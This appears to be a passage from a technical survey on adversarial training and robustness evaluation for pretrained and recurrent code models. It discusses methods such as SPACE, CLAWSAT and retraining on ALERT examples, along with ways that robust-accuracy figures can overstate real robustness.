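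Online training with simple random sampling made the models more robust than the usual offline method and ran about ten times faster. The random attack didn't need a slow search, but it always ran against the current model, which apparently can matter more than the attack's strength. Ivgi and Berant found that running a stronger, search-based attack online still improved robustness significantly on three data sets, enough in their view to justify the extra computation.

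For code, this suggests that someone with a limited budget should shorten the refresh interval before strengthening the search. This is a guess, because program rewrites differ from text edits. For example, random renaming barely lowers code2seq's score, so random sampling during training may find too few harmful names to improve the model much, even if the names are refreshed often.

In *CLAWSAT*, Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022) tested a refresh schedule on code. Their *staggered adversarial training* fine-tunes a model already pre-trained on code. Each epoch starts with an ordinary pass over the original programs. If the epoch number is a multiple of $\tau$, a second pass follows, in which the algorithm attacks the current model on each batch and immediately trains the model on the rewritten programs. They call $\tau$ the attack frequency, although a larger $\tau$ means fewer attacks.

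Jia and colleagues varied $\tau$ from an attack in every batch to an attack every ten epochs. Fine-tuning lasted ten epochs, so the longest interval allowed only one adversarial pass. The best setting was $\tau = 1$, an attack every epoch. On Python code summarization, for example, it gave an F1 under attack of 40.70, compared with 32.65 for attacks in every batch.

They explain this by saying that fine-tuning too hard for robustness can overwrite what the model learned in pre-training, and that a milder schedule preserves more of it. During fine-tuning, the weights moved a distance of 208 with ordinary training, 233 with the staggered schedule and 323 with attacks in every batch. These distances fit the explanation but don't show that the smaller movement caused the better scores.

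Jia and colleagues present the schedule as a way to attack less often, but in the printed algorithm, $\tau = 1$ still attacks every batch once per epoch. Attacking inside each batch during a single pass takes the same number of searches. If their code follows the printed algorithm, the benefit at $\tau = 1$ would have to come from the separate ordinary pass, the order of the two passes, or the larger number of weight updates per epoch.

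The interval also means something different here from the refresh interval of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. Their procedure includes an adversarial loss in every batch, and a longer interval makes the words in it older. In staggered training, the model uses each rewritten program right after the attack produces it, so the examples are always fresh, and a longer interval adds epochs of ordinary training between attacks. The results of Jia and colleagues therefore don't conflict with those of Ivgi and Berant, and they don't support training on old fillings.

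Changing $\tau$ has much the same effect as changing $\lambda$, because both shift the balance between ordinary and adversarial training. With $\tau = 1$, the model makes one ordinary pass for each adversarial pass, which is roughly like $\lambda = 0.5$. The ordinary share rises to two thirds with $\tau = 2$ and to about 91% with $\tau = 10$, which is close to ordinary training. The correspondence isn't exact, because alternating between two losses doesn't produce the same updates as minimizing their sum. But if a test changes only $\tau$, a better result could come from when the attacks happened or from how much ordinary code the model saw. Separating the two would require changing the interval while adjusting the weight of the adversarial loss to keep the overall balance the same.

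## Fine-tuning CodeBERT-style and larger pretrained models

Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, needed only five epochs to fine-tune CodeBERT for vulnerability detection. The model has already learned most of what it needs during pretraining, so adversarial training has few updates in which to change how it uses names. Adversarial examples are also harder to find than for the small models in most earlier experiments.

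Using gradients to search for new names is difficult with CodeBERT, partly because it splits many names into several pieces, called *subwords*. The search scores each piece separately, and the best pieces may not make a sensible name together. A vocabulary of 50,000 pieces allows 125 trillion three-piece names. A new name can also have more or fewer pieces than the old one, which shifts every token after it, and the gradient at the old pieces can't be used to predict the effect of that shift.

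The other reason is computing time. A search that averages 200 queries per program runs the model as many times as 200 epochs of training. Dipongkor and colleagues measured at most 0.0032 seconds per prediction for CodeBERT and similar models, and 0.167 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama. At those speeds, 200 queries for each of 22,000 training programs would take up to four hours with a CodeBERT-sized model and more than eight days with Code Llama. Min-max training would have to repeat the search at every refresh.

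### Fine-tuning on examples found once

The simplest way to limit computation is to search once and train on the results. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang and colleagues ran ALERT on the training set of each fine-tuned model. They skipped programs the model already got wrong and programs with no local variable to rename. For every other program, they kept one rewrite, either the first that fooled the model or, if none did, the one that lowered its confidence most. They added these rewrites to the original training set and fine-tuned the model on the combined set.

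To measure the effect, they reused test programs whose rewrites had fooled the old models, so the old models score 0% on those rewrites by construction. The table shows the new models' accuracy on rewrites found by ALERT and MHM, both limited to the same natural names.

| Task | Training programs | CodeBERT, ALERT / MHM | GraphCodeBERT, ALERT / MHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 21,854 | 88.11% / 80.46% | 89.04% / 80.81% |
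| Clone detection | 90,102 | 87.31% / 59.33% | 91.70% / 48.28% |
| Authorship | 528 | 87.36% / 63.89% | 96.21% / 98.72% |

These excellent figures may overstate the new models' robustness, because Yang and colleagues don't report attacking those models again. ALERT stops at the first rewrite that fools the model, so its examples often lie just past the point where the old model changes its answer. Almost any further training moves that point a little and could correct the model's answers on some of these examples. The experiment has no control, such as a model trained further on ordinary or randomly renamed code, to show how many. Yang and colleagues also don't report accuracy on unmodified programs after the extra training.

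The MHM results are cause for concern even without a new attack on the retrained models. In clone detection, the retrained GraphCodeBERT still misclassifies more than half of the old MHM examples, although they use the same pool of names as ALERT. The authorship figures are based on little data, since ALERT had fooled CodeBERT on at most 43 of the 132 test files.

*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* repeated the design with three attacks and again tested the models on existing examples. Fine-tuning on examples from its own attack, GraphCodeAttack, worked about as well as fine-tuning on ALERT's and better than fine-tuning on CARROT's, even though GraphCodeAttack made its training examples without feedback from the model. Either searching for harmful rewrites adds little during training, or testing on existing examples is too easy to show the benefit.

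### SPACE: moving the search into the embeddings

Li and colleagues' method, SPACE (Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Embeddings), shifts the vectors that represent names instead of searching over the names themselves. These vectors are continuous, so the search can follow the gradient, as it does for images.

SPACE shifts only identifiers, such as the names of variables, functions and classes, because a change to a keyword like `if` could correspond to a different program. It also shifts every occurrence of an identifier in the same way, just as a renaming has to change every occurrence. If `index2dict` occurs four times, SPACE learns one shift for `index`, one for `2` and one for `dict`, and adds the same three shifts at all four places.

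Let $e(x)$ be the embeddings of all the pieces in program $x$, and let $\delta_i$ be the shift for identifier $i$. The full perturbation $\delta$ contains a copy of $\delta_i$ at every occurrence of identifier $i$ and zeros everywhere else. The objective is

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon \text{ for all } i} L\big(w,\, e(x)+\delta,\, y\big)\Big]$$

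where $\epsilon$ limits the length of each shift. For each mini-batch, training works as follows:

1. Set all shifts to zero.
2. Add the shifts to the embeddings and run the model forward and backward. The backward pass gives a gradient for the weights and a gradient $g_i$ for each shift.
3. Move each shift a distance $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and shorten it to $\epsilon$ if it has become too long:
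$$\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\left(\delta_i + \eta\,\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K$ rounds, then update the weights once, using the average of the $K$ weight gradients.

Li and colleagues use $K = 3$, so a batch takes three forward and backward passes instead of hundreds of queries per program. The first round sets all shifts to zero, so a third of each weight update comes from the unmodified program. The other two thirds come from the shifts after one and two search steps.

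A shifted embedding may not match any real name, as with the blended embeddings in the search by Srikant and colleagues. A small shift could move `queue` from $(1, 0)$, its position in the earlier two-dimensional example, to $(1, 0.1)$, where there is no word.

The shifts in SPACE are also very small. For vulnerability detection, $\eta$ was 0.0005, so in the algorithm as printed, the model never trains on a shift longer than 0.001. Two different words are probably hundreds of times further apart. SPACE therefore solves the inner maximization over a different set from $Q(x)$, one that includes points that aren't programs and excludes nearly every real renaming. A low worst-case loss within $\epsilon$ doesn't guarantee a low loss after `buffer` is renamed to `queue`.

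Training against small shifts in the identifiers' embeddings can still help against renaming. *HotFlip* estimates the change in loss from replacing token $a$ with token $b$ as $(e_b - e_a)\cdot g$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the tokens' embeddings and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. The worst small shift raises the loss by about its length times the length of $g$, so training against such shifts pushes $g$ towards zero at the identifiers. This lowers the estimated harm of every renaming at once. The estimate is poor for large shifts, however, so experiments are needed to determine whether the benefit extends to real names.

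Li and colleagues tested GraphCodeBERT on vulnerability detection in C functions. Their comparisons separate the effect of the search from the effect of where they apply the shifts. The last two columns are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Training | Clean accuracy | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.06% | 55.17% | 76.95% |
| Random program rewrites | 63.47% | 56.24% | 75.91% |
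| Random shifts, all tokens | 64.41% | 54.89% | 74.75% |
| Worst-case shifts, all tokens | 64.45% | 52.36% | 73.53% |
| Random shifts, identifiers only | 65.08% | 50.27% | 69.54% |
| SPACE | 66.12% | 44.32% | 65.89% |

SPACE is the most robust model against both attacks, but the search for the worst-case perturbation explains only part of its advantage. Against ALERT, random shifts of the identifiers lower the attack's success rate by 7.4 points, and choosing the worst direction lowers it by another 3.7. Against MHM, the search accounts for slightly more than half of the gain. Random shifts of identifiers also work better than worst-case shifts of all tokens, so at least here, perturbing the right tokens matters more than finding the worst perturbation.

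The attack figures for ordinary training match those Yang and colleagues published for their own GraphCodeBERT, apart from two swapped digits in a column for ALERT's greedy stage. Li and colleagues may have copied them instead of attacking their own baseline. That would hardly affect the conclusion, because the model trained on random rewrites is nearly as easy to fool. Every result also comes from a single training run, which is a larger worry. With 2,700 test programs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, so the 2-point gain on clean code is uncertain, though the 11-point drop under ALERT is harder to explain by chance.

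Even so, ALERT makes the SPACE model misclassify about two thirds of the programs it otherwise gets right. This leaves roughly 23% of all test programs correctly classified under attack, compared with 15% after ordinary training. Always predicting the more common of the two labels would give at least 50% accuracy, with or without an attack, so the SPACE result is still poor despite the improvement.

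The results on other tasks look better, but the tests were easier. Code search is scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right function always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. To create the attacked test set, Li and colleagues applied the three transformations that were most effective in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments. They used the same rewritten programs for every model and did not search for the rewrites that would harm each one most.

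| Model | Clean, ordinary / SPACE | Rewritten, ordinary / SPACE |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 69.3 / 70.2 | 63.8 / 68.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.3 / 72.4 | 64.7 / 70.3 |

SPACE removes about two thirds of the loss caused by these rewrites. On a separate Python test set that renames all function arguments to `arg_0`, `arg_1` and so on, SPACE raised GraphCodeBERT's score from 35.2 to 41.3. This result is useful because the argument names no longer contain any hints from the programmer, and the test includes changes much larger than the shifts used in training.

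### CLAWSAT: adversarial examples during pretraining

SPACE starts from a finished pretrained model. Jia and colleagues also change the pretraining, hoping that robustness learned there will carry over to later tasks. Their system, CLAWSAT, combines a pretraining method, CLAW, with the staggered adversarial training described earlier. They present CLAWSAT as an approach for pretrained models, but their main experiments use a two-layer LSTM pretrained on about half a million methods per language, and they did not test CodeBERT.

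CLAW uses *contrastive learning*, which needs no labels. The model turns each program into a vector and learns to give two versions of the same program similar vectors, and different programs dissimilar ones. For versions 1 and 2 of a program, the loss in one direction is

$$\ell = -\ln \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1, z_2)/t)}{\sum_{k \neq 1} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1, z_k)/t)}$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two vectors, the sum runs over everything else in the batch, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, and the *temperature* $t$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose $t = 0.5$ and the batch contains one other program, with a similarity of 0.1. If the two versions have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.18. If a harmful renaming lowers their similarity to 0.3, the loss rises to 0.51.

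An earlier method, ContraCode, makes a second version of each program with random rewrites. CLAW adds a third version by picking a random site in the program and using gradients to find the word that moves the program's vector furthest from the original. This inner maximization is over the distance between vectors instead of the error on a task. Training then pulls the original towards the random version, and the random version towards the adversarial one.

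The ablation shows how much each stage contributes. Each cell gives the F1 for Python code summarization, first on clean programs and then under attack, where the attacker can change one site.

| Pretraining | Ordinary fine-tuning | Attack in every batch | Staggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.33 / 26.16 | 33.03 / 32.20 | not reported |
| ContraCode | 36.28 / 28.97 | 35.88 / 31.29 | 41.01 / 39.80 |
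| CLAW | 36.57 / 29.97 | 32.97 / 32.65 | 42.12 / 40.70 |

Nearly all the robustness comes from fine-tuning. Replacing ordinary fine-tuning with the staggered schedule adds 10.8 points under attack to the ContraCode model, and then replacing ContraCode with CLAW adds only 0.9. CLAW's advantage is clearer when Jia and colleagues freeze the pretrained weights and train only the part that writes the summary. F1 under attack is then 19.05 with CLAW and 15.47 with ContraCode. Adversarial pretraining seems to produce a more robust encoder, but fine-tuning overwrites most of the difference.

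The choice of rewrites also matters more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. When pretraining uses all rewrites, fine-tuning on renamings and other replacements gives 40.54 under attack, about as good as fine-tuning on all of them. Fine-tuning only on inserted statements gives 34.91. Changing the kind of rewrite used in pretraining changes the score by less than a point.

For ContraCode with an attack in every batch, another table in the same paper gives 32.80 and 32.39 instead of 35.88 and 31.29. Because of the missing cell, we also can't tell whether the staggered schedule needs any pretraining. Oddly, staggered training raises the *clean* score of the ContraCode model by almost 5 points in Python but leaves it unchanged in Java. The schedule makes two passes over the data per epoch, so the Python model may have needed more training. The Java set is more than twice as large, which fits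 this explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning for twice as many epochs would have been a fairer control.

On other tasks and models the gains are much smaller. In Python code completion, where the model writes the next six tokens, the CLAW model reaches an F1 under attack of 57.21 with the staggered schedule and 57.12 with attacks in every batch, compared with 54.75 after ordinary fine-tuning. In clone detection, all the pretrained models score within half a point of each other under attack. Jia and colleagues also tested Python summarization on a small Transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers, where CLAWSAT raised F1 under attack to 35.53, from 32.86 with ContraCode. This 2.7-point gain is less than a quarter of the LSTM's 11.7, partly because the attack did less damage to the Transformer.

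### Larger models and code generation

The authorship study by Dipongkor and colleagues is a reason for caution about assuming that larger models become robust without special training. They fine-tuned seven models to identify the author of a LeetCode solution, then had GPT-4 rewrite the solutions in 28 ways. The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong after the rewriting, first for the programs each model had got right and then for those every model had got right.

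| Model | Parameters | Own correct programs | Shared correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 15.72% | 10.96% |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 16.64% | 11.22% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 17.83% | 13.40% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 17.92% | 11.77% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 25.42% | 16.05% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 28.74% | 19.20% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 56.57% | not reported |

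The Code Llama figure is the least reliable. Dipongkor and colleagues couldn't fit full fine-tuning into memory, so they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here with 0.24% as many parameters as the full model. They also tuned the settings less thoroughly. Code Llama's weakness may therefore come from the limited fine-tuning rather than its size. The larger models are still easier to fool when Code Llama is excluded, but they also differ from the smaller ones in architecture and pretraining, and six models are too few to separate these causes.

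GPT-4 wrote these rewrites without any information about the model under attack, so they aren't worst cases either. Dipongkor and colleagues compared renaming attacks on the five smallest models and found that GPT-4's renamings succeeded 18% to 25% of the time, while ALERT's succeeded 67% to 80% of the time. The smaller models are therefore robust only relative to the larger ones, and only against an attacker who doesn't search. ALERT needs a model trained to fill in hidden words, so it couldn't attack DeepSeek-Coder or Code Llama, and the study doesn't show whether the ranking would hold under a search-based attack.

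The two ContraBERT models allow a small controlled comparison because they are CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with extra contrastive pretraining on randomly rewritten programs. The extra pretraining lowered the attack success rate on the shared programs from 13.40% to 10.96% for CodeBERT and from 11.77% to 11.22% for GraphCodeBERT. As with CLAW, pretraining on rewritten programs helped only a little after fine-tuning.

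Adversarial training is harder for models that generate code, because the correct output may depend on the names in the input. If an attack renames `buffer` to `queue` in an unfinished function, the expected continuation has to use `queue` as well. Otherwise, training would teach the model to write names that no longer exist. Li and colleagues met this problem when they tested models that answer questions about code, and they renamed identifiers in the questions and answers too.

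None of these experiments applies min-max training to a current large code model. SPACE comes closest for a pretrained Transformer, but it searches over shifted embeddings instead of programs, and its base models have only 125 million parameters. The more recent work on large models described earlier, such as *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), fine-tunes on fixed sets of perturbed inputs. A survey of AI security for code by Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, lists adversarial training as a defence for older neural vulnerability detectors. For Transformers and large language models, however, it lists data augmentation and checking that the model gives equivalent programs the same answer, and describes these as only a partial remedy.

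## Measuring robust accuracy and detecting false robustness

The number of programs the SPACE model still gets right under attack by ALERT depends on both ALERT's success rate and the model's clean accuracy. Papers on code models mostly report only one or two of these three scores, and any one of them can mislead by itself.

### Three scores and a worked example

Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer for program $x$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For $n$ test programs, clean accuracy $A$ and robust accuracy $R$ are

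$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{q \in Q(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(q(x_i)) = y_i]$$

The minimum is 1 only if the model is right under every allowed rewrite, including the one that leaves the program as it is. The attack success rate $S$ is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns wrong:

$$S = \frac{A - R}{A}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = A\,(1 - S)$$

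Here are the scores for an invented model on 1,000 programs, before and after adversarial training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right without an attack | 800 | 760 |
| Turned wrong by the attack | 480 | 304 |
| Still right under attack | 320 | 456 |
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Attack success rate | 60% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy | 32% | 45.6% |

The success rate shows only that the attack now fails most of the time. The model is still wrong on more than half of all programs under attack, and it has lost 4 points on ordinary code.

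The attack's success rate can fall without any improvement in robust accuracy. Suppose that after training, the model gets 200 of the 480 fragile programs wrong without any attack, which leaves 600 programs it gets right. The attack makes it get the other 280 fragile programs wrong, so the success rate drops from 60% to 46.7% (280 of 600), while robust accuracy stays at 32%.

Robust accuracy misleads when one label is much more common than the other. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, used a test set in which 22,450 of 23,144 functions were labelled not vulnerable. A detector that labels every function not vulnerable would have clean and robust accuracy of 97.0% on this set, since no rewrite can change its output. CodeBERT, fine-tuned on similarly unbalanced data, reached 96.2% accuracy but found only 11% of the vulnerable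 functions. Evaluations of such tasks therefore need to report robust accuracy separately for each label. The figure for vulnerable functions matters most, because attackers want to hide those.

Definitions of robustness also differ between papers. Bielik and Vechev count a prediction as robust if, under every rewrite tried, the model is either right or declines to answer. By this measure, their graph-based Transformer for predicting types is 99.98% robust. But it declines to answer for about 70% of the unmodified samples. It gets 29.3% right, and 90% of those stay right under every rewrite, which is about 26% of all samples. The 99.98% figure is relevant to someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong types, and the 26% figure to someone who wants types filled in.

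Ratios also need care because they don't show absolute accuracy. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* reports that adversarial training with CARROT raised robustness to 5.3 times its original level on average. A model whose accuracy under attack rose from 4% to 21% would have improved by about that ratio, but it would still be wrong on about four programs in five.

### Why every measured figure is an upper bound

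A practical attack tries only some of the rewrites in $Q(x)$, and a model that is right on all of those may still fail on another. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the measured attack success rate is a lower bound on the true rate. In the example above, robust accuracy after training is at most 45.6%. A stronger search over the same rewrites could lower this bound but not raise it.

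The measured gap between clean and robust accuracy depends on the search used to find adversarial transformations. In *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models*, a simple random walk lowered the models' performance by more than 40%, MHM by 75.5% on average and CARROT's renaming by 87.2%. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, relative cuts of 40%, 75.5% and 87.2% would leave 54%, 22% and 12%. When several attacks are run, counting a program as robust only if it survives all of them gives the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy.

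A bound also depends on which rewrites the attack can make. In experiments by Du and colleagues, MHM succeeded almost three times as often as ALERT, and a random-substitution attack called WIR-Random succeeded almost twice as often as ALERT. ALERT uses only natural names, while MHM can use arbitrary ones, so a model that MHM breaks might still withstand every natural name. MHM's result therefore bounds robustness only to arbitrary names, while ALERT's result bounds robustness to both natural and arbitrary names.

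Bielik and Vechev test each sample with 1,300 modifications, 65 times as many as in each training pass, to come close to the true number of vulnerable samples. Of these modifications, 1,000 only rename and 300 also change the program's structure. Even this many random tries can miss rare failures. If $m$ independent random tries all fail to fool the model, the share of modifications that fool it could still be as high as about $3/m$ (with 95% confidence, for large $m$), which is 0.23% for 1,300 tries. If an attacker could choose among 15,000 names for one variable, 0.23% would be about 35 harmful names, which a guided search might find easily.

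Ramakrishnan and colleagues justify sampling only 10 of the 32,768 five-step sequences by saying that the attack's strength saturates very quickly. Their evidence is a test of one adversarially trained seq2seq model on Java methods, with a clean F1 of 37.8:

| Sequences tried | F1 under attack | Further drop since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.7 | – |
| 20 | 28.5 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 27.9 | 0.6 |
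| 40 | 27.6 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 27.4 | 0.2 |

The score is still falling at 50 sequences, where the total drop from the clean score is 28% greater than at 10. It falls by 1.2 points when the number of sequences doubles from 10 to 20, and by 0.9 when it doubles again to 40. The decline therefore slows much less per doubling than it does per row of the table, where it looks nearly finished because each row adds only ten sequences. If each further doubling lowered the score by three quarters as much as the one before, trying all the sequences would bring F1 down to about 25. This is a rough guess from rounded figures, but the table doesn't rule it out.

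Because of this problem, the adversarially trained model's F1 of 29.7 is too high, but the comparison with ordinary training still holds. With 10 sequences, the ordinary model's F1 on the same data had already fallen to 9.8, and more sequences would probably lower it further. The adversarially trained model's F1 would have to fall far more than the table suggests for the ordinary model to score higher.

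### Checks for false robustness

A model can score well because it has become robust or because the test is poor. The following checks help tell these apart, starting with the one that papers on pretrained code models most often skip.

Testers should run a new attack on the trained model. The retraining experiments with ALERT replayed old adversarial examples instead, which can overstate robustness. Suppose ten names fool the old model on each program, and the attack stored only one of them. If training corrects each harmful name with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the model scores about 90% on the replay but has only a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of withstanding all ten names for a given program. If the model scores high on the old examples but a new attack succeeds almost as often as before, that is a sign that the training failed.

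At least one of the new attacks should use a search method that was not used in training. A model can adapt to the rewrites that one search tends to produce, such as the names usually selected by a single gradient step, and remain weak against names that the search misses. Its score then stays high under the training attack but drops towards the ordinary model's level when a different search is run over the same set of rewrites. Bielik and Vechev use the same unguided sampler in training and testing, so their evaluation, with its 1,300 tries, meets the budget test much better than it meets this one.

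Holding out a transformation tests whether the model has learned anything beyond the transformations it trained on. With the eight transformations of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, this would mean training on seven and attacking with the eighth. The held-out transformation should differ in kind from the rest, because success on renamed parameters is unsurprising after training on renamed local variables. A model fails the test if it does no better on the unseen transformation than an ordinarily trained model. Even a trivial unseen change can reduce performance. Li and colleagues found that PDBERT, a small model pretrained to predict dependencies in code, lost about 6.9% of its performance when they removed the newline characters it had seen in training.

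Evaluators should increase the search budget, preferably by doubling it each time, until the score stops falling. If the score is still falling at the largest budget, the test has given an upper bound on robust accuracy but has not reached a plateau. When every budget is tested on the same programs and each larger search includes all the transformations tried in the smaller ones, any further drop in the score comes from real failures, not sampling noise.

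Ramakrishnan and colleagues had a practical reason to stop at 10 sequences. For code2seq, creating, filling and scoring 10 sequences for 20,000 programs took a little over three hours, so 50 sequences would take about 16 hours per model. The same 16 hours could instead cover about 1,000 sequences for each of 1,000 randomly chosen programs, which would give a less precise average but a much better idea of where the decline ends.

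Gradient attacks need to be compared with a search that uses no gradients, because training can make the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the harmful rewrites. This is called *gradient masking*. For example, the loss may be almost flat around the placeholder in a program sketch but high at the embedding of `parser`. The gradient then doesn't point towards `parser`, although using that name still makes the model predict wrongly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) shows how to get around defences that mask gradients. A warning sign of masking is that a gradient attack does no better than random search with the same number of tries, or does worse than names found by attacking a different model.

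The models of Ramakrishnan and colleagues pass a weak form of this check. These are F1 scores for seq2seq on the same Java data as above, with one transformation per program:

| Training | Random words | Words chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.5 | 17.2 |
| Min-max | 34.3 | 32.8 |

After min-max training, words chosen using gradients still do more harm than words chosen at random, but the advantage has shrunk from 6.3 points to 1.5. This could be because few harmful words are left or because the gradient has become a poorer guide to them. The random attack isn't enough to show which, because it tries only one word per hole, but a random search with several hundred words per hole could be. This is less of a concern for the SPACE results, even though SPACE pushes gradients towards zero, because MHM and ALERT don't use the attacked model's gradients.

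Attacks that use another model's gradients are harder to interpret. Names that Wang and colleagues chose using CodeT5+'s gradients affected the code search model OASIS more than names that DAMP chose using OASIS's own gradients. This resembles gradient masking, and OASIS was trained with robustness as an aim, but the two attacks also optimized different objectives, which could explain the result. A fair test would use the same objective with both models' gradients.

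Every successful rewrite has to pass the validity checks again, since a search against a more robust model may produce stranger programs. If the success rate falls sharply once invalid programs are removed, many of the attack's successes came from broken code. Counting invalid rewrites can also make the model look less robust than it is, so the measured accuracy is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on robust accuracy.

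Finally, a gain should appear consistently across several training runs with different random seeds. Bielik and Vechev trained each model three times. Adversarial training changed the robustness of their graph convolutional network from 49.1% (with a standard deviation of 1.1) to 49.3% (3.1), which is no evidence of a gain. For DeepTyper, a recurrent model, the change from 52.4% (1.2) to 55.1% (2.6) is about as large as the spread between runs. Averaging results over training seeds is informative, but if the attack also uses random seeds, a program that fails under any one of them isn't robust.

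### When a model meets a different attack

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* has the fullest comparison. It presents CODA, an attack that compares a program with similar ones from other classes to decide what to change. The experiments fine-tuned models on examples from CODA, CARROT or ALERT, then measured how many of the errors exposed by each attack had disappeared. The paper gives the percentages for CODA and its improvements over the other two. The other rows below follow from those figures if the improvements are relative:

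| Fine-tuned on examples from | CARROT's errors removed | ALERT's errors removed | CODA's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 56% | 52% | 50% |
| ALERT | 47% | 59% | 58% |
| CODA | 62% | 66% | 74% |

Fine-tuning on one attack's examples protects best against that same attack. Training on ALERT's examples removes 59% of ALERT's errors but only 47% of CARROT's. If the reported improvements are percentage-point differences rather than relative reductions, this gap is even larger. Each kind of fine-tuning also gives some protection against the other attacks, and CODA's examples usually help more against ALERT and CARROT than those attacks' own examples do. CODA did worse than ALERT or CARROT in five cases, which the paper explains by the similarity between training and test examples from the same attack.

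The test apparently used a fixed collection of examples, so the percentages may reflect how the model handles familiar names more than what a new search would find. The same caution applies to the replayed examples in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*. The paper compares training on ALERT's examples with training on CARROT's using Cliff's delta, which is based on how often a score from one group is better than a score from the other. The delta of 0.444 in ALERT's favour means that, if there were no ties, ALERT's score would be better in about 72% of pairs. In authorship attribution and vulnerability detection, examples from CARROT and from the paper's own attack remained difficult to defend against, even though the test only replayed them.

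Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked each trained model directly, and in one case the attack determined which defence performed best. The table gives the F1 of seq2seq models on another Java data set. The attacker applies five transformations, but training used only one at a time.

| Training | Random words | Words chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.8 | 11.5 |
| Data augmentation | 31.7 | 23.5 |
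| Min-max | 31.3 | 26.3 |

With random words, data augmentation leads min-max training by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. With gradient-chosen words, min-max training leads by 2.8 points. Someone who tested only with random words would have missed this advantage and seen no reason to use the inner search. Min-max training came first in the other 31 of the paper's 32 comparisons, so this reversal is an exception.

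### Small average drops under fixed rewrites

Many recent evaluations of larger models don't search for worst-case transformations. Li and colleagues, for example, applied four fixed rewrites to C and C++ functions: negating a condition and swapping its branches, splitting a compound condition into separate branches, converting between loop types, and turning comparisons such as `a < b` into `b > a`. They made a separate variant for each position where a rewrite applied, which gave 48,182 variants of 23,144 functions.

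The average drop in performance was 15.8% for negated conditions but only 1.3% for split ones. UniXcoder lost 0.1% on average over the rewrites, and Li and colleagues describe it as strongly robust. Many of its answers may still have changed, because this figure measures only the change in overall performance.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions because gains offset losses. Suppose a detector is right on 750 of 1,000 functions, and a rewrite turns 100 right answers wrong and 99 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls only from 75.0% to 74.9%, but the rewrite has overturned 13.3% of the correct predictions. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in another experiment, when they replaced identifiers and strings with neutral labels such as `VAR0`. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on vulnerable and safe functions, fell by only 1% because the models raised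 fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities. An attacker who wants to hide a vulnerability benefits from those misses regardless of the change in false alarms.

Averaging over variants also hides failures that an attacker could choose. If every function has ten variants and the model fails on one of them, its average accuracy is 90% but its robust accuracy is zero. Li and colleagues could calculate worst-case accuracy from the predictions they already have, by grouping the variants of each function and counting the function as correct only if the model is right on all of them. This would still be a mild test, because functions have only about two variants on average, each variant changes one position, and the attack neither combines rewrites nor chooses names.

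UniXcoder's 0.1% may not generalize. In the authorship experiments by Dipongkor and colleagues, which used a different task and different rewrites, UniXcoder was easier to fool than CodeBERT.

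## Gains reported for recurrent, path-based and graph models

Two studies from 2020 provide most of the evidence on min-max training for code. In method naming, this training doubled one model's score under attack. In type inference, it raised robustness by at most seven percentage points, and one model hardly improved.

### Method naming with seq2seq and code2seq

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used two Java and two Python data sets. The full training sets contain between 408,000 and 694,000 methods each, too many to attack repeatedly, so they drew 150,000 methods from each data set for training, 10,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. They trained seq2seq for 10 epochs and code2seq for 20.

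The table shows F1 when the attacker uses gradients to choose words. The first figure in each cell is for an attack with one transformation, and the second is for an attack with five. Min-max training always used one transformation at a time.

| Data set | seq2seq, ordinary | seq2seq, min-max | code2seq, ordinary | code2seq, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| java-small | 23.3 / 11.5 | 32.0 / 26.3 | 24.6 / 15.5 | 31.6 / 27.3 |
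| CodeSearchNet Java | 17.2 / 9.8 | 32.8 / 29.7 | 19.6 / 12.1 | 27.5 / 22.0 |
| CodeSearchNet Python | 16.2 / 10.4 | 32.2 / 29.4 | 21.0 / 15.6 | 23.8 / 20.6 |
| Py150 (Python) | 22.0 / 16.5 | 37.1 / 33.4 | 23.7 / 18.2 | 29.5 / 25.1 |

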